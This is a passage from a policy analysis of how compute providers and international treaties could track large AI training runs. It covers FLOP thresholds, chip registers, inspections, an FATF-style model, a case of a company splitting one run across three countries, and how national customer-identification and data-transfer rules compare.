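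- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without telling the authorities.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state would report the run before it began and give access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal, with some exceptions for uses such as medicine. For further training of models that already existed, the limit would be 10^23.

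The sample customer would pass the first limit in under two hours and the second after about a week. Its full run would be 13 times the legal maximum.

A second set of rules applies to the hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would submit a register of these clusters with the location, type, number and network connections of the chips, and serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need permission, and the state would have to give 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

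These duties formally bind states, which would impose them on cloud companies through their own laws. A company could keep its large data centres but would have to allow inspectors and cameras inside, declare what its chips were doing and let inspectors rerun some of the work to check its declarations. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, the company would have to switch it off. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

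The register and inspection results would go to a new Coalition Technical Body, which would have to pass everything to the American and Chinese governments. The draft has no rule on identifying cloud customers, but such a rule would matter less than in the other proposals because inspectors would monitor the computing work directly. Customers from countries outside the treaty could still rent monitored chips, although the commentary suggests that members could ban this if necessary.

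A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, could then demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty would allow members to sabotage or bomb a data centre.

The Council is also the draft's weak point, because it must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected secret site. Either power could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Permanent inspectors at declared sites would not help find undeclared ones, so detection would depend on spies, satellites and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They also expect the 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce, since finding a cluster of fewer than 100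 chips could be quite difficult.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes that "custodians" of computing hardware report their AI computation totals to a national agency and to an international one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. At a later stage, the hardware would send its usage figures directly to the international agency, so custodians could not simply leave some out. The international agency and the member states would agree on a limit, which would then become law in each country.

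### What the verification papers add

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and the means of verifying them. Only two, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Miotti and colleagues, include customer identification by compute providers. (Koopmanschap co-wrote the first.) Seven include a register of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors and five include reports on computing use. Researchers who design AI treaties have mostly chosen to track hardware, unlike the governments that regulate providers, which have mostly chosen to record customers.

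*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes "compute accounting", which could use a register of chips to show that nobody broke a limit. A data centre records what its chips do, and a verifier checks the records, partly by rerunning some of the work on machines that both sides trust. The data centre then shows that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for an illegal run.

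The sample customer's cluster provides 8.8 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 6.9 million chip-hours. To prove that no such run took place, the operator would have to account for the other 1.9 million, or 22% of the total. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, it would have to account for 92%. A lower limit therefore requires much more intrusive checking of the same machines. If the verifier suspected that the operator could exceed 40% utilisation, the operator would have to account for more chip-hours under either limit.

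*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six layers of verification, so that anyone cheating has to defeat more than one. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, devices on and outside the chips, and reruns of declared work.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic in and out of a cluster when rival states may not trust each other's recording equipment. The record would serve as evidence of how the operator used the cluster. Others would still have to decide whether that use was allowed, and the method does not cover undeclared clusters.

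Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first with undeclared clusters. They cite work by Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to find the buildings housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI could identify which companies own 15.7 million of the chips. It searched only for large sites and had only public information, so intelligence agencies should do better. But satellites reliably find only data centres above about 10 MW, and the sample customer's 5 MW cluster could be in a smaller one.

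Customer records could narrow this gap slightly, since a provider that reported a large customer would also reveal that it had a large cluster. But they would not expose a provider that was hiding its cluster.

### The anti-money-laundering model

Both Egan and Heim and Heim and colleagues suggest copying the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It works in three steps:

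1. It sets a common standard of 40 recommendations, which include rules on how banks should identify customers and their beneficial owners. Each member writes these into its own law.
2. Experts from other countries review each member's laws and how well they work in practice, and the FATF publishes the results.
3. It lists countries with serious failings. Those on the "grey list" have promised to fix their problems under closer monitoring. For those on the "black list", it calls on members to apply stricter checks or countermeasures. In August 2023, the black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

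The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) cannot fine a country or a bank. Its lists work because banks elsewhere become wary of customers from a listed country, which makes trade and borrowing more expensive. Access to the American banking system also depends partly on meeting FATF standards.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does not collect customer files. Each country has a financial intelligence unit that receives reports from its own banks, and 166 of these units exchange information through a separate organisation, the Egmont Group. A version of the FATF for computing power could make countries' rules more alike, but countries would also need something like the Egmont Group to notice when one customer uses providers in three countries.

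### How far the model carries over

The best argument for the comparison with banking is the small number of companies involved. Far fewer firms can supply a large training cluster than can offer bank accounts. In 2023 Egan and Heim cited an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, only a minority of which housed AI chips. There are more now, but reviewers could still visit a good share of them. Banks and other financial firms spent an estimated $274 billion on compliance in 2022, largely because they have to screen so many ordinary people. A rule limited to the largest AI developers would cover few customers and so avoid most of this kind of cost.

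Reporting rules are harder to apply to state-owned providers. A private bank reports suspicious customers to the government, but when a state-owned cloud trains a model for its own government, the official who receives the report may work for the customer. China's state telecom companies run a large part of its computing network, and other countries are building public clusters too. FATF reviewers face similar problems with state-owned banks, but unlike money laundering, leadership in AI is an open national goal for many governments.

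Secrecy limits what both providers and regulators can see. Providers usually can't see a customer's code, so even an honest one may misjudge what a cluster is doing. Governments also exempt some sites from ordinary regulation. Britain's cybersecurity bill exempts data centres run by the intelligence agencies, and the EU's energy database excludes those that serve only defence and civil protection. A reviewer can learn a lot about a bank from a sample of customer files, but one who couldn't enter a military data centre would learn nothing about the runs that other governments worry about most. To address this, the draft treaty allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, which might seem unfair to countries that had to accept full inspections.

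The rivalry between the United States and China doesn't rule out a common standard, since both belong to the FATF. But it makes sharing customer data much harder, because a list of a country's largest AI projects would be valuable intelligence. Heim and colleagues give each side a reason for distrust. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services when asked, and in 2022 the US government used its foreign surveillance powers to access more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

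Smaller countries have a different incentive, because they could attract developers by offering cheap power and asking few questions, at least until they were blacklisted. Heim and colleagues compare this to Ireland's success in attracting multinationals with low taxes.

The threat behind a computing blacklist would be the loss of advanced chips. Under the "club approach" that Heim and colleagues discuss, the United States and its allies would export these chips only to countries with suitable oversight. The American export control of November 2026 already resembles this slightly, since it requires chip suppliers to obtain records of customer checks from data centres abroad. But Washington imposed it alone and decided which customers were of concern. The threat also weakens as China makes more of its own chips. A site in Zhengzhou, for example, has 60,000 Chinese-made accelerators and so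 does not rely on American ones.

Reviews would also have to be more frequent. The FATF reviews each country only once every several years, while a developer can finish a large training run in three months.

### One training run in three countries

Suppose three countries agree that a provider must report any customer whose use reaches 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the EU requires developers to give notice. The sample company sets up a subsidiary in each country, and each subsidiary rents part of the cluster for the same 90 days.

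| Country | Accelerators | Estimate at 40% utilisation | Maximum at peak speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,536 | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| B | 1,536 | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| C | 1,024 | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total | 4,096 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

Nobody files a report, because no provider sees usage of even half the threshold. Counting peak speed instead would catch the company in countries A and B, but also many customers whose real use was less than half the threshold.

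Recording computing speed as well as total computation would help providers detect a simpler form of evasion. The company could rent all 4,096 accelerators in country A for 30 days, then copy the partly trained model to country B and later to country C, doing the same in each. Each provider would count only 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. But reaching 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,200 accelerators, so each provider would see that its cluster was fast enough to do so. This is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record both figures. If the three parts run at the same time, the speed test fails too, since no provider supplies more than 1,536 accelerators.

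How practical the side-by-side version is depends on the software. Ordinary training methods need very fast connections between chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), newer methods might make do with typical internet speeds, and start-ups have used them to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Those models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether these methods can scale to the largest ones. But training across three big, well-connected clusters is much easier than training across thousands of home computers, and China's tests across distant sites suggest it can work well.

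To catch the company, the three countries would need several things that none of the provider rules now in force requires:

1. **A shared identity.** The three subsidiaries have different names and tax numbers. Each provider would have to record the ultimate parent under an identifier that works across borders. Finance has one, the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for companies. Beneficial owners would help if the subsidiaries had no common parent on paper, but five investors with 20% each would all fall below the 25% test used in the United States. The provider would then have to find out who actually controlled the business.
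2. **A much lower filing level.** A total is useful only if the parts are in it. If providers filed figures for every customer above 10^24 FLOP, the company would need at least 13 providers to stay hidden. The rule would then cover anyone renting about 320 accelerators for 90 days, at a cost of roughly $1.4 million.
3. **The same arithmetic.** If all three providers assumed 30% utilisation instead of 40%, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. They should file the chip model, the number of chips and the hours, and leave the conversion to whoever adds them up.
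4. **A time limit.** A chatbot company that used 500 accelerators continuously at the same utilisation would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 19 months without training anything. Counting only the past six or twelve months would avoid this, although a patient developer could stretch out its run.
5. **Somebody to add the figures.** This could be an international office or the three governments exchanging files. Egan and Heim also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets organisations find the names their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. The providers would then share totals only for customers that matched.

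Even a correct total would not prove that the subsidiaries were sharing one training run, because they might be doing three unrelated jobs. Providers already measure how much data enters and leaves a cluster, so a steady exchange among the three sites would be strong evidence of a single run. An official would still have to ask the company for an explanation.

The scheme also depends on every country taking part. If country C stayed out, the figures from A and B would total 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would not trigger an alert. The company could therefore avoid detection by placing only a quarter of its chips in a country outside the agreement.

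Scher and colleagues' treaty would catch the same plan without anyone having to add up the compute used in its three parts, because each part exceeds the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Each cluster is also large enough to require registration and inspectors. To stay under the 16-chip limit, the company would have to spread its accelerators over 256 sites, and the draft would still treat them as one cluster if they were working together. But the FLOP limit would also ban most of the training that large developers now do.

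Neither approach works well for what Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute the machines. There may be no single customer to identify and no provider to file reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the internet scholar Milton Mueller goes further, arguing that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all such infrastructure. His objection would be decisive if volunteers could train the most capable models, but developers still use very large clusters for these. Kryś and colleagues think some tools, such as export controls, will remain useful even if training becomes more spread out.

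### What governments have agreed

Governments have agreed on principles for AI but not on common rules for compute providers. In 2019 the G20 group of major economies, which includes the United States and China, adopted nonbinding AI principles. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which promised cooperation on AI risks.

In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that they never describe AI governance as a race or rivalry. Turobov takes this as evidence that the group has built real cooperation. The finding shows that rivals can keep agreeing on a text, but friendly wording is easier to agree on when nobody has to open a data centre to inspectors.

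At the G20 summit in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global AI compact that would include human oversight, transparency and a ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism, according to Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*. These principles cover AI systems and their uses, not computing power rental.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, which Burnham announced on 30 November 2026, is the latest attempt. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails":

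- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

None of the four mentions compute providers, customer identification or a FLOP threshold. The reporting duty would fall on developers, as it does under the EU's AI Act.

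Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami later in December, and these may be more specific. Andy Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*), but he has also said the world can't wait until then to act (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

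The compact would need the approval of both the United States and China, and the Trump administration resists international regulation of AI. Few people know what form the compact will take, according to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. One person familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the compact might have to start as something like a "coalition of the willing". A smaller group of countries could agree on provider rules more easily, but a developer could then avoid them by renting compute in a country that had not joined.

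If negotiators wanted to include providers, they could do so under two of the guardrails. Independent experts could check a developer's account of a training run against the provider's invoices. Keeping powerful AI away from bad actors is also harder if no one is required to identify who rents the chips.

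## How the rules compare

Suppose the sample company places the same order, 4,096 accelerators for 90 days, with a cloud provider in each jurisdiction in turn. Each provider owns its building and obeys the rules. The company trains one model and plans to sell it in the EU.

| Provider in | Must it identify the company first? | Customer record | Official list of facilities | Report of the run to local officials | What officials learn without asking |
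| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | Yes, though no rule expressly bans serving a company that fails the check | Seven items, including a stated purpose, kept for five years after the company leaves | None | None | Whom to contact at the provider |
| Russia | Yes | Proof of identity by an approved method | Voluntary, though the provider itself must register | None | The provider's register entry; perhaps the customer's connection times and traffic, through SORM |
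| China | Yes | Verified company name; network logs for at least six months | No single list, but energy reviews and monitoring cover many large sites | None, unless the company opens an AI service to the Chinese public | Basic customer details and IP addresses; the cluster's load, if it is monitored |
| EU | No | No set content | Energy database, from 500 kW | From the developer | The site's yearly energy use; the developer's notice |
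| UK, under the Bill | No | No set content | Operators of sites from 1 MW give Ofcom their details | None | That the operator has at least one large site |
| Australia | No | No set content | Only sites that mainly serve government or critical companies | None | Usually nothing |
| Singapore, under the 2026 law | No | No set content | Energy licence, from 3 MW | None | Who operates the site |
| South Korea, under the AI Basic Act | No | No set content | None | None below 10^26 FLOP | Nothing |

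Only India, Russia and China require providers to identify their corporate customers. All three apply the same check whether a customer spends $17.7 million or rents a single server, and none requires the provider to record how many accelerators the customer rents. That number is on the invoice, which officials would normally have to request.

Officials in China and the EU receive the most information without asking, but the information differs. A Chinese official may have the company's name in one system and a record of 4.1 EFLOPS coming into use in another, but no notice that anyone is training a model. In the EU, the developer notifies the European Commission about the model, but the Commission has no list of cloud customers to check the notice against. In India, CERT-In's directions require companies and government bodies generally to name a contact person, so the resulting list doesn't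 show who owns accelerators.

The developer's duty to notify the Commission doesn't depend on where the chips are, so the company would have to notify it even after training in Mumbai, while Indian officials would receive no notice.

The developer's notice would also be due much earlier than the operator's energy report. If the run began on 1 January 2027, the notice would be due by 26 March at the latest, while the energy report for 2027 would be due by 15 May 2028, more than 13 months after the run.

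### Does any provider have to report a training run?

As far as the public record shows, none of these laws requires a compute provider to report that a customer is training an AI model, though there are four possible exceptions.

A cloud company that trains its own large model must notify the Commission, but only as the developer.

CERT-In might be able to order a provider to list its large AI customers, but a provider that receives no order does not have to report them.

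The US export licence for the Emirati company G42 has unpublished reporting conditions, which may cover training runs. Even if they do, they bind only one company, not providers in general.

China's computing power network comes closest to having providers report every run. It collects real-time data from clusters. If that data included the customer's name, the amount of computation and its purpose, the provider would in effect be reporting every run, although no published rule describes the data collection that way. Without the name, officials could still try to match the cluster's load with the customer details that licensed data centres send to the telecom regulator.

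### The company brings its own chips

If the company instead buys its 512 servers and installs them in a colocation hall, it becomes a tenant of the data-centre operator, and no cloud provider is involved.

Russia's hosting law probably stops applying, along with its identity check and SORM requirements. In the EU, investigators probably can no longer send an e-Evidence order to the operator, which supplies space and power but stores no data. Australia's Act becomes harder to apply for a similar reason. In China, the cluster could fall outside MIIT's interconnection system because the company isn't offering its capacity to anyone else.

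India's record-keeping rule still applies because it names data centres as well as cloud providers. China's licence and real-name rules also still apply because they cover space rental. The EU's energy database and Singapore's energy licence apply to the building, regardless of who owns the servers.

The British government's factsheet defines a data-centre service as a structure for housing, connecting and operating IT equipment, together with its power, cooling and security. This definition clearly covers a colocation hall and probably covers a cloud provider's own building.

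The evidence changes everywhere. No invoice lists 8.8 million chip-hours, and the operator has only a contract for about 5 MW and a meter reading of up to 11 gigawatt-hours. That much electricity corresponds to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP with the company's chips, but it would correspond to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP with chips that did twice as much work per watt. To check the developer's figure, an official would first have to find out which chips were in the hall.

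### The company rents through a reseller

In this version the cloud provider owns the chips again, but it rents them to a reseller, which rents them to the company. This does not affect the rules about buildings and developers. The identity rules still apply, but the cloud provider now checks the reseller.

In India and China, the reseller should then identify the company if the reseller itself counts as a cloud provider. Neither country makes the reseller pass the company's name to the provider, so an investigator would need both the reseller's and the provider's records to connect the company to the machines. China partly remedies this by requiring resellers in its computing power network to register with a node. In Russia, foreign companies often have to buy through an intermediary. A reseller that rents out hosting there would presumably have to join the provider register and identify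 its own customers, but an agent that only signs the contract might not.

The rules are harder to apply when the reseller is foreign. It is unclear whether India's customer-file duty applies abroad, and a reseller with no Russian office can't join the Russian register. The provider's customer record could then be valid but identify only the reseller, which has never trained a model.

EU rules require no identity check, with or without a reseller, but the reseller itself may not have to register. To meet NIS2's size test, a small reseller's turnover and balance sheet must both exceed €10 million. The sample contract would take its turnover past that amount, but its balance sheet could stay below it because the reseller owns no chips. A company with ten employees could therefore resell a cluster of this size without appearing on the NIS2 register.

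### How purpose shapes the data

The real-name rules in India, Russia and China mainly serve to trace crime or misuse. An investigator typically starts with an IP address and a time, and needs a name. The records India requires are designed for this search and include IP addresses, time stamps and dates of hire. The number of chips would rarely help identify a fraudster or hacker, so the rules don't require anyone to record it.

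NIS2, the British Bill, Australia's Act and Singapore's security licence are meant to make services resilient. During an outage, a regulator needs to know whom to call and how many people are affected, so it collects contact details and incident reports. It pays most attention to services that many others depend on, and even a very large private training cluster can therefore be a low priority.

The EU's energy database and Singapore's energy licence are about efficiency, which officials can measure for a whole building. Splitting the figures by tenant would add work without improving the average.

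Sovereignty rules concern who could give the provider orders or cut off its supplies. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would have auditors examine the provider's owners, staff and software. Even at the Act's lowest level, a provider would have to consider whether its subcontractors are subject to proper checks and oversight, according to Wilson Sonsini. These rules protect customers, so providers do not have to investigate them. China's security reviews of cloud platforms and purchases also focus on suppliers.

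Officials who want to allocate computing power need to know about the machines. China's network records the type and location of a resource because a scheduler can't send work to a cluster without information about what is in it. The EU proposal, as published by the Council of the EU, contains a smaller example. Data-centre projects could apply for "strategic" status partly on the ground that they use accelerators designed or made in the EU. Applicants relying on this would have to supply evidence, so the Commission would learn about their chips.

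The AI Act has yet another purpose, to address the risks of powerful models, and is the only EU law here that requires a notice about a training run.

Purpose also limits what providers may collect on their own initiative. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) cite a ruling by the EU's top court that the "legitimate interests" that can justify using personal data don't allow a company to stockpile it for the police when this is unrelated to the company's own business. A European cloud provider can keep what it needs for billing and security, but it would probably need a law to support keeping the kind of five-year file on individual customers that India requires.

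### A foreign demand for customer records

Suppose the sample company rents its cluster in Frankfurt from a provider that also does business in India. CERT-In orders the provider to send all seven items in its customer file. (The provider may not have them all, since EU law doesn't require it to collect them.)

Two EU laws apply to the file. The names, email addresses and telephone numbers of the company's staff are personal data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects. The company's name, the rental dates and the stated purpose are mostly non-personal and fall under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025.

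**Personal data.** Under the guidelines, a provider that receives a demand from a foreign authority needs a legal basis for disclosing the data, which the demand itself does not supply, and a separate ground for sending the data out of the EU. A treaty that lets the authority approach companies directly can supply both. If the treaty only arranges cooperation between governments, the provider should generally refer the authority to the competent officials in its own country.

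Without a suitable treaty, the provider has few legal grounds for disclosing the data. Consent is usually inappropriate, and the provider can't rely on its contract with the customer. Legitimate interests might work in exceptional cases, but the European Data Protection Board has found, in a specific situation, that people's rights outweighed a company's interest in avoiding foreign penalties. The EU does not appear to have found data protection adequate in India, China or Russia, so the provider would also need safeguards or a narrow exception for the transfer. The exceptions mainly suit occasional disclosures, so a near-real-time feed to CERT-In would be very hard to justify under them.

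**Non-personal data.** Here, too, a treaty can make the demand enforceable. If there is none and compliance could break EU or national law, for instance by revealing trade secrets, Article 32 of the Data Act allows disclosure only if:

- the foreign system requires the order to be specific, and to give reasons and show that it is proportionate
- a court there can review the provider's objection
- that court can take account of the interests that EU or national law protects

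The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a stricter test than the text of Article 32. According to its *International governmental access to data*, without a treaty, a provider can share the data only if doing so breaks no EU or national law and the foreign system has adequate safeguards. Article 32 applies the three conditions only where there is a risk of conflict. The difference would matter for a harmless record, such as the dates of a rental that the company had already announced.

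The three countries raise different problems:

- **India.** Providers can go to court, as SnTHostings did. But CERT-In's directions do not require its orders to give reasons or show proportionality, so the provider would have to find that requirement elsewhere in Indian law.
- **China.** The police and state security agencies can require technical support. A provider would have to show that a Chinese court could review its objection and weigh EU interests, which looks difficult in a national-security case.
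- **Russia.** A written request would face the same tests. SORM involves no request at all, so the provider could not examine the order or warn its customer. Connecting a Frankfurt data centre to it would be hard to reconcile with the provider's duty to prevent foreign government access that conflicts with EU law.

If trade secrets are at stake, the provider may ask the relevant national authority for an opinion. If the demand might affect national security or defence, it must ask. If the authority does not answer within a month, the provider may refuse the demand. When disclosure is lawful, the provider should send the minimum and tell the customer first, unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

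The result also depends on where the records are and who receives the demand. The Data Act protects only data held in the EU, so it would not cover a file in the provider's Mumbai office, though the GDPR might still apply to any personal data in the file. If Chinese police sent their demand to a parent company in China, which then asked its Frankfurt subsidiary for the file, Article 48 of the GDPR would not apply, but the subsidiary would still need a legal basis and a ground for the transfer. Cloud providers must state on their websites which jurisdiction each service's infrastructure is subject to, so a customer can consider some of this before signing.

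EU law does not protect a provider from punishment abroad. A refusal could expose its staff in India to prosecution or put its Chinese licence at risk. The safest arrangement is to keep each region's customer records separate, controlled by different staff, but that would make it harder to notice a company splitting one training run among several countries. A treaty could permit the exchange, but it would need safeguards for personal data. The Board knew of few treaties that allow direct requests to companies, and its example, a protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime, was not yet in force in June 2025.

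The EU's pending Digital Omnibus may soon move the boundary between the two laws by changing the definition of personal data. A narrower definition could leave more of the customer file under the Data Act. In March 2026 EU leaders called for agreement on all such packages by the end of the year, according to the Council of the EU. But EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber in New York, reported that the data rules were moving more slowly than the AI amendments.
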